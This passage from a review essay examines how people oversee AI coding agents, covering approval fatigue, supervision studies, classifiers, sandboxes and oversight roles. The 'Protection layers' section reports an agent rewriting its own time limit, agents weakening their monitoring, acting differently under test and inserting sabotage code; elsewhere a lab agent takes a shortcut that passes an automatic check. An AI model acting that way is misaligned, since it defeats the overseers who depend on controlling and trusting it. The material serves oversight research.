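A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. However, experience also grows with time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

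The fall in comments is also ambiguous, because reviewers may write less when they read less or when there is less wrong. Reviews also came later, at a median of 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, but this includes the time before anyone opened the pull request.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the code, so we can't tell from their data whether reviewers let more faults through. Anthropic's experiment doesn't have this problem, because the planted command was always dangerous.

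### Whether this is a vigilance decrement

Both patterns resemble the vigilance decrement, since people object less often the longer they go on. But Mackworth's observers had to spot the signal for themselves, while an approval prompt halts the agent, so nobody can overlook it. Approvers fail instead when reading or judging the request.

In this respect a permission prompt is more like the tone for a vigilance pedal, which train drivers can also learn to answer without thinking. The habit matters more with a permission prompt, because clicking "approve" is supposed to mean that someone has understood the action.

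The timescales differ as well. A half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. The GitHub reviewers had nights and weekends off throughout the seven months and still became more approving, so fatigue within a single session can't explain the change. More likely, they had learned something about the agents, correctly or not. The testers' decline happened within one session, where fatigue and practice at clicking "approve" would look the same.

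People needing stronger evidence before they object could explain part of both patterns, as it may in vigilance research, but researchers can't test this without knowing how often the same people refuse harmless requests.

Employers could measure both kinds of error by occasionally planting a fake dangerous request among the real ones, as airports do with images of weapons. This would be safe because the software can change the text of the prompt without running the command. None of these studies tested whether fake requests would keep approvers careful for months.

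## Supervising AI agents that run without step-by-step approval

Many coding agents no longer stop for approval before each action. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, so they should make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is.

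The person still sets the task, reviews the plan, watches the work, interrupts it if necessary and checks the result. This is closer to monitoring than approving, because nothing forces the person to look at the work between reviewing the plan and checking the result.

### How developers divide their attention

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. Much of the work comes before the agent starts, when developers write standing instructions, list things the agent may never delete, and split large jobs into pieces they can test separately. They find it hard to judge how much to spell out, because an agent may miss a requirement that any colleague would take for granted.

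Many developers draft a plan with the agent, and sometimes write some of the code themselves to show what they want. Afterwards, they tend to treat the plan as an accurate record of what the agent did, though it may not be.

People who supervise AI agents rarely watch them work. Most read an agent's reasoning only when something seems wrong, and they rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Interrupting an agent doesn't always help. One developer found that an agent doesn't get back on track after being corrected, so the developer has to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

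Checking the result takes the most effort. One developer reads every line of code that will go into a larger system, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several developers treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. After each fix, the developer may have to reread all the code, because the agent may have changed other parts too.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews also date from summer 2025. People who leave an agent running for an hour may have more reason to watch it, or may do something else instead.

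### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people but gives less detail about what each was thinking. It appeared in February, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

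More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users can object when a permission prompt appears, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data can't show that experienced users catch as many mistakes as new users, let alone more.

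Users interrupt agents for several reasons, not only to correct mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study did not count the mistakes that users let pass, so it gives no hit rate, meaning the share of mistakes that users caught.

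The rise in interruptions could also reflect longer turns. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long as new users', both groups would interrupt equally often per minute. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

The two groups probably differed from the start, too. The figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Because Anthropic reports auto-approval by session but interruptions by turn, we can't tell whether people interrupted the agent in the same sessions in which they auto-approved its actions.

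Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns leave little time to intervene. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, and these are the turns that would require sustained monitoring.

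Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The user is therefore more of a fallback than a monitor, but the study can't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

### Missing faults in finished work

A controlled experiment can count the mistakes that usage data leave out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that automatic checks exposed, and in two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

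Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which gives some reason to doubt that the heavy users in Anthropic's data had become better supervisors just by using the tool more.

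An obvious failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Agents in a biology laboratory

A correct answer can hide a mistake in how an agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether agents could do ordinary analysis by methods scientists would accept.

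In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had produced its answer.

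Auditing agents' work can take longer than the task seems to justify. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Real-time monitoring is easier if the person knows what to look for. In another task, the agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should rise and fall alternately when a fly walks, so any other pattern would mean something had already gone wrong.

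This check can still miss a serious error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks normal. Because the team didn't watch agents continuously, the case shows what a useful monitoring display might contain but not how well someone using it would perform.

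The researchers also disagreed about steering, which means guiding and limiting the agent before it starts. An agent given a short prompt had to work out the method itself and might choose badly, while a detailed prompt gave it more help but required the scientists to do much of the thinking. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. Ordinary users face a similar choice, since explaining every step can take as long as doing the work.

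Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand an agent, can see what it is doing and have control over it. They argue that companies too often provide the means to intervene without meeting these conditions. The fly case supports this, because a pause button would not have helped someone who saw only a plausible result.

### Supervising several agents at once

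A developer waiting for one agent to finish can start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers who did this regularly. Most ran two to four agents at once, and three was the most common number. By the fan-out formula, one person can handle about two and a half agents if each works for 45 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention.

All 14 developers found that coordinating the agents took effort. They forgot what they had told each one, or discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Agents working on the same files could also make conflicting changes, and one developer found that resolving them took longer than doing the jobs in sequence.

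Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which jobs can run together, records what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which ones need attention. Sixteen developers worked on sets of six small programming jobs for up to 20 minutes, once with the tool and once with their usual kind of setup.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
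| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, but the last two were not. People could keep more agents busy without feeling noticeably more able to control them. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but the developer still has to understand its work to correct it.

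The experiment didn't require participants to review the code, so it can't show whether supervising more agents made them miss more faults. It also doesn't separate the effects of the dashboard from those of the planning advice. Of the eight people who used the tool first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it.

How well agents ask for help also affects how many of them one person can supervise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, they needed human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6%. An employer that compares agents only by accuracy could therefore underestimate how many reviewers it needs.

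### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They combine Bainbridge's argument about people who only monitor with the evidence that people tire of approving actions.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues don't report a case in which the whole loop has occurred.

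Their broader claim is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Much of it concerns people using AI to write or make decisions, rather than supervising agents over months. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, which is weak evidence of whether those people could spot an agent's mistake. Passi also co-authored the developer interviews and the laboratory fieldwork, so the three works aren't fully independent.

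Dissanayake and colleagues, however, found that participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Participants may have improved only because they got used to the study, and a single session can't show a slow loss of skill. Still, overseers might improve if they regularly learned what they had missed, which most users never do.

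Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, often in the middle of a complicated plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible. They accept that better tools will help, but argue that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or make up for a user who doesn't understand the task.

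Some of the proposed remedies require the overseer to think at the right moment. For example, people could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Others work even if the overseer is tired. An employer can rotate staff, schedule work without AI, plant known errors to see whether people catch them, and assign a reviewer who doesn't benefit if the work is approved. Such a reviewer is unusual in coding, where the person supervising the agent generally also wants the job finished soon.

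Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, if an employer rewards long reviews, some reviewers will leave the page open while they do something else.

Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic advises against rules that require approval of every action. Mitchell and colleagues also favour saving people's attention for important decisions and letting them review related changes together. They differ mainly over whether current users are supervising well, which neither usage figures nor a position paper can settle.

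### Protection layers and boundaries

Transport automation relies on several conditions that make a human supervisor's job manageable. Coding agents meet some of these conditions, depending on how people set up the agents.

Claude Code's classifier works partly like automatic train protection (ATP). It once stopped an agent at Anthropic from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. But ATP compares a speed with a limit, while the classifier has to judge what the user wanted and what an action might do. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary mistakes may get through less often.

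An agent must also not be able to tamper with its protection layer. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 system for automating research that tried to rewrite its time limit when its experiments ran too long. Some agents have weakened the monitoring meant to check them, and some behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested.

Blocking an action is safer than warning about it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when explicitly warned, 56% accepted the malicious code.

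Driverless metros and level 3 cars operate only in certain places, and a developer can similarly confine an agent with a sandbox, which isolates its tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability. The comparison holds well for an agent editing a copy of a project with no network access, but it fails once the agent has a password for a live database, because its actions can then reach well beyond the project folder and affect other people.

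Many organisations limit how long an agent can work on its own. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention. These limits give people regular chances to check the agent's work, but a single step can still delete a database.

### Stopping and time to react

The main advantage of coding agents over transport is that most can pause safely between steps. But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and may leave a set of related changes half finished.

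Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action were equally likely to be irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. But these actions probably cluster in particular jobs, so most coding runs may contain none. The developer should find out whether a job is likely to involve irreversible actions before letting the agent run unsupervised.

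An agent that asks a question can wait all night for the answer, whereas a driver in a level 3 car may get only ten seconds to respond. But someone who has to spot an agent's mistake during the run has much less time. Long and colleagues cite measurements of agents producing text six to nine times as fast as an adult can read. If an agent wrote continuously for 45 minutes, reading everything would take about five to six and a half hours. The real gap is smaller because agents also spend time waiting for tests and other programs, but nobody can follow a long run by reading all of it.

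### Known failures and capable overseers

Railway operators know many of the ways their equipment can fail and write procedures for them, although the Yokohama train showed that they don't know all of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred at both low and high levels of agent autonomy, but took different forms.

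Such a list can help people decide what to check, but it falls well short of a railway's fault procedures, so this part of the comparison mostly doesn't hold. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. A developer who has learned how an agent fails when it asks before every command may therefore be unprepared for its failures in auto mode.

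Train drivers and pilots also have to qualify before they can supervise the automation, but anyone can start a coding agent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The silent-defect experiment suggests that knowing the language would have made the developer's review more reliable, though even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the defects.

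An employer can meet this condition by assigning a reviewer who could have done the work. The skill studies suggest that such reviewers will be harder to find if agents take over the tasks from which new programmers learn. The condition may also be harder to meet outside software. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking legal or medical advice can require much of the expertise needed to produce it.

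### What each role needs

The table uses the five roles defined by Feng and colleagues. "Shown for AI" means at least one study of people working with AI supports the entry, sometimes with a small sample. For skill, the studies are the Trio programming experiment for operators, the silent-defect experiment for collaborators and the invoice experiment for approvers. "Inferred from transport" means the need is plausible but the main evidence comes from drivers, pilots or train staff. "Untested" means neither kind of evidence addresses the need directly.

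| Role | Skill | Vigilance | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Understanding the work well enough to find errors, which handing it over can prevent (shown for AI) | Little, because doing the work gives constant feedback (inferred from transport) | Control over every action (inferred from transport) |
| Collaborator | Ability to do the agent's share as well, in order to check it (shown for AI) | Looking for faults that no test or alarm reveals (shown for AI) | Power to take back any part of the work (inferred from transport) |
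| Consultant | Enough knowledge of the subject to correct the agent's approach (untested) | Following the work closely enough to give useful advice (untested) | A way to stop or redirect the agent if it ignores advice (inferred from transport) |
| Approver | Ability to judge what an action will lead to, given the relevant facts (shown for AI) | Reading late requests as carefully as early ones (shown for AI) | Power to refuse an action in a way the agent can't work around (untested) |
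| Observer | Ability to recognise a failing run and know what a shutdown will leave unfinished (untested) | Noticing rare failures unprompted over long periods (inferred from transport) | An off-switch that works before serious harm occurs (inferred from transport) |
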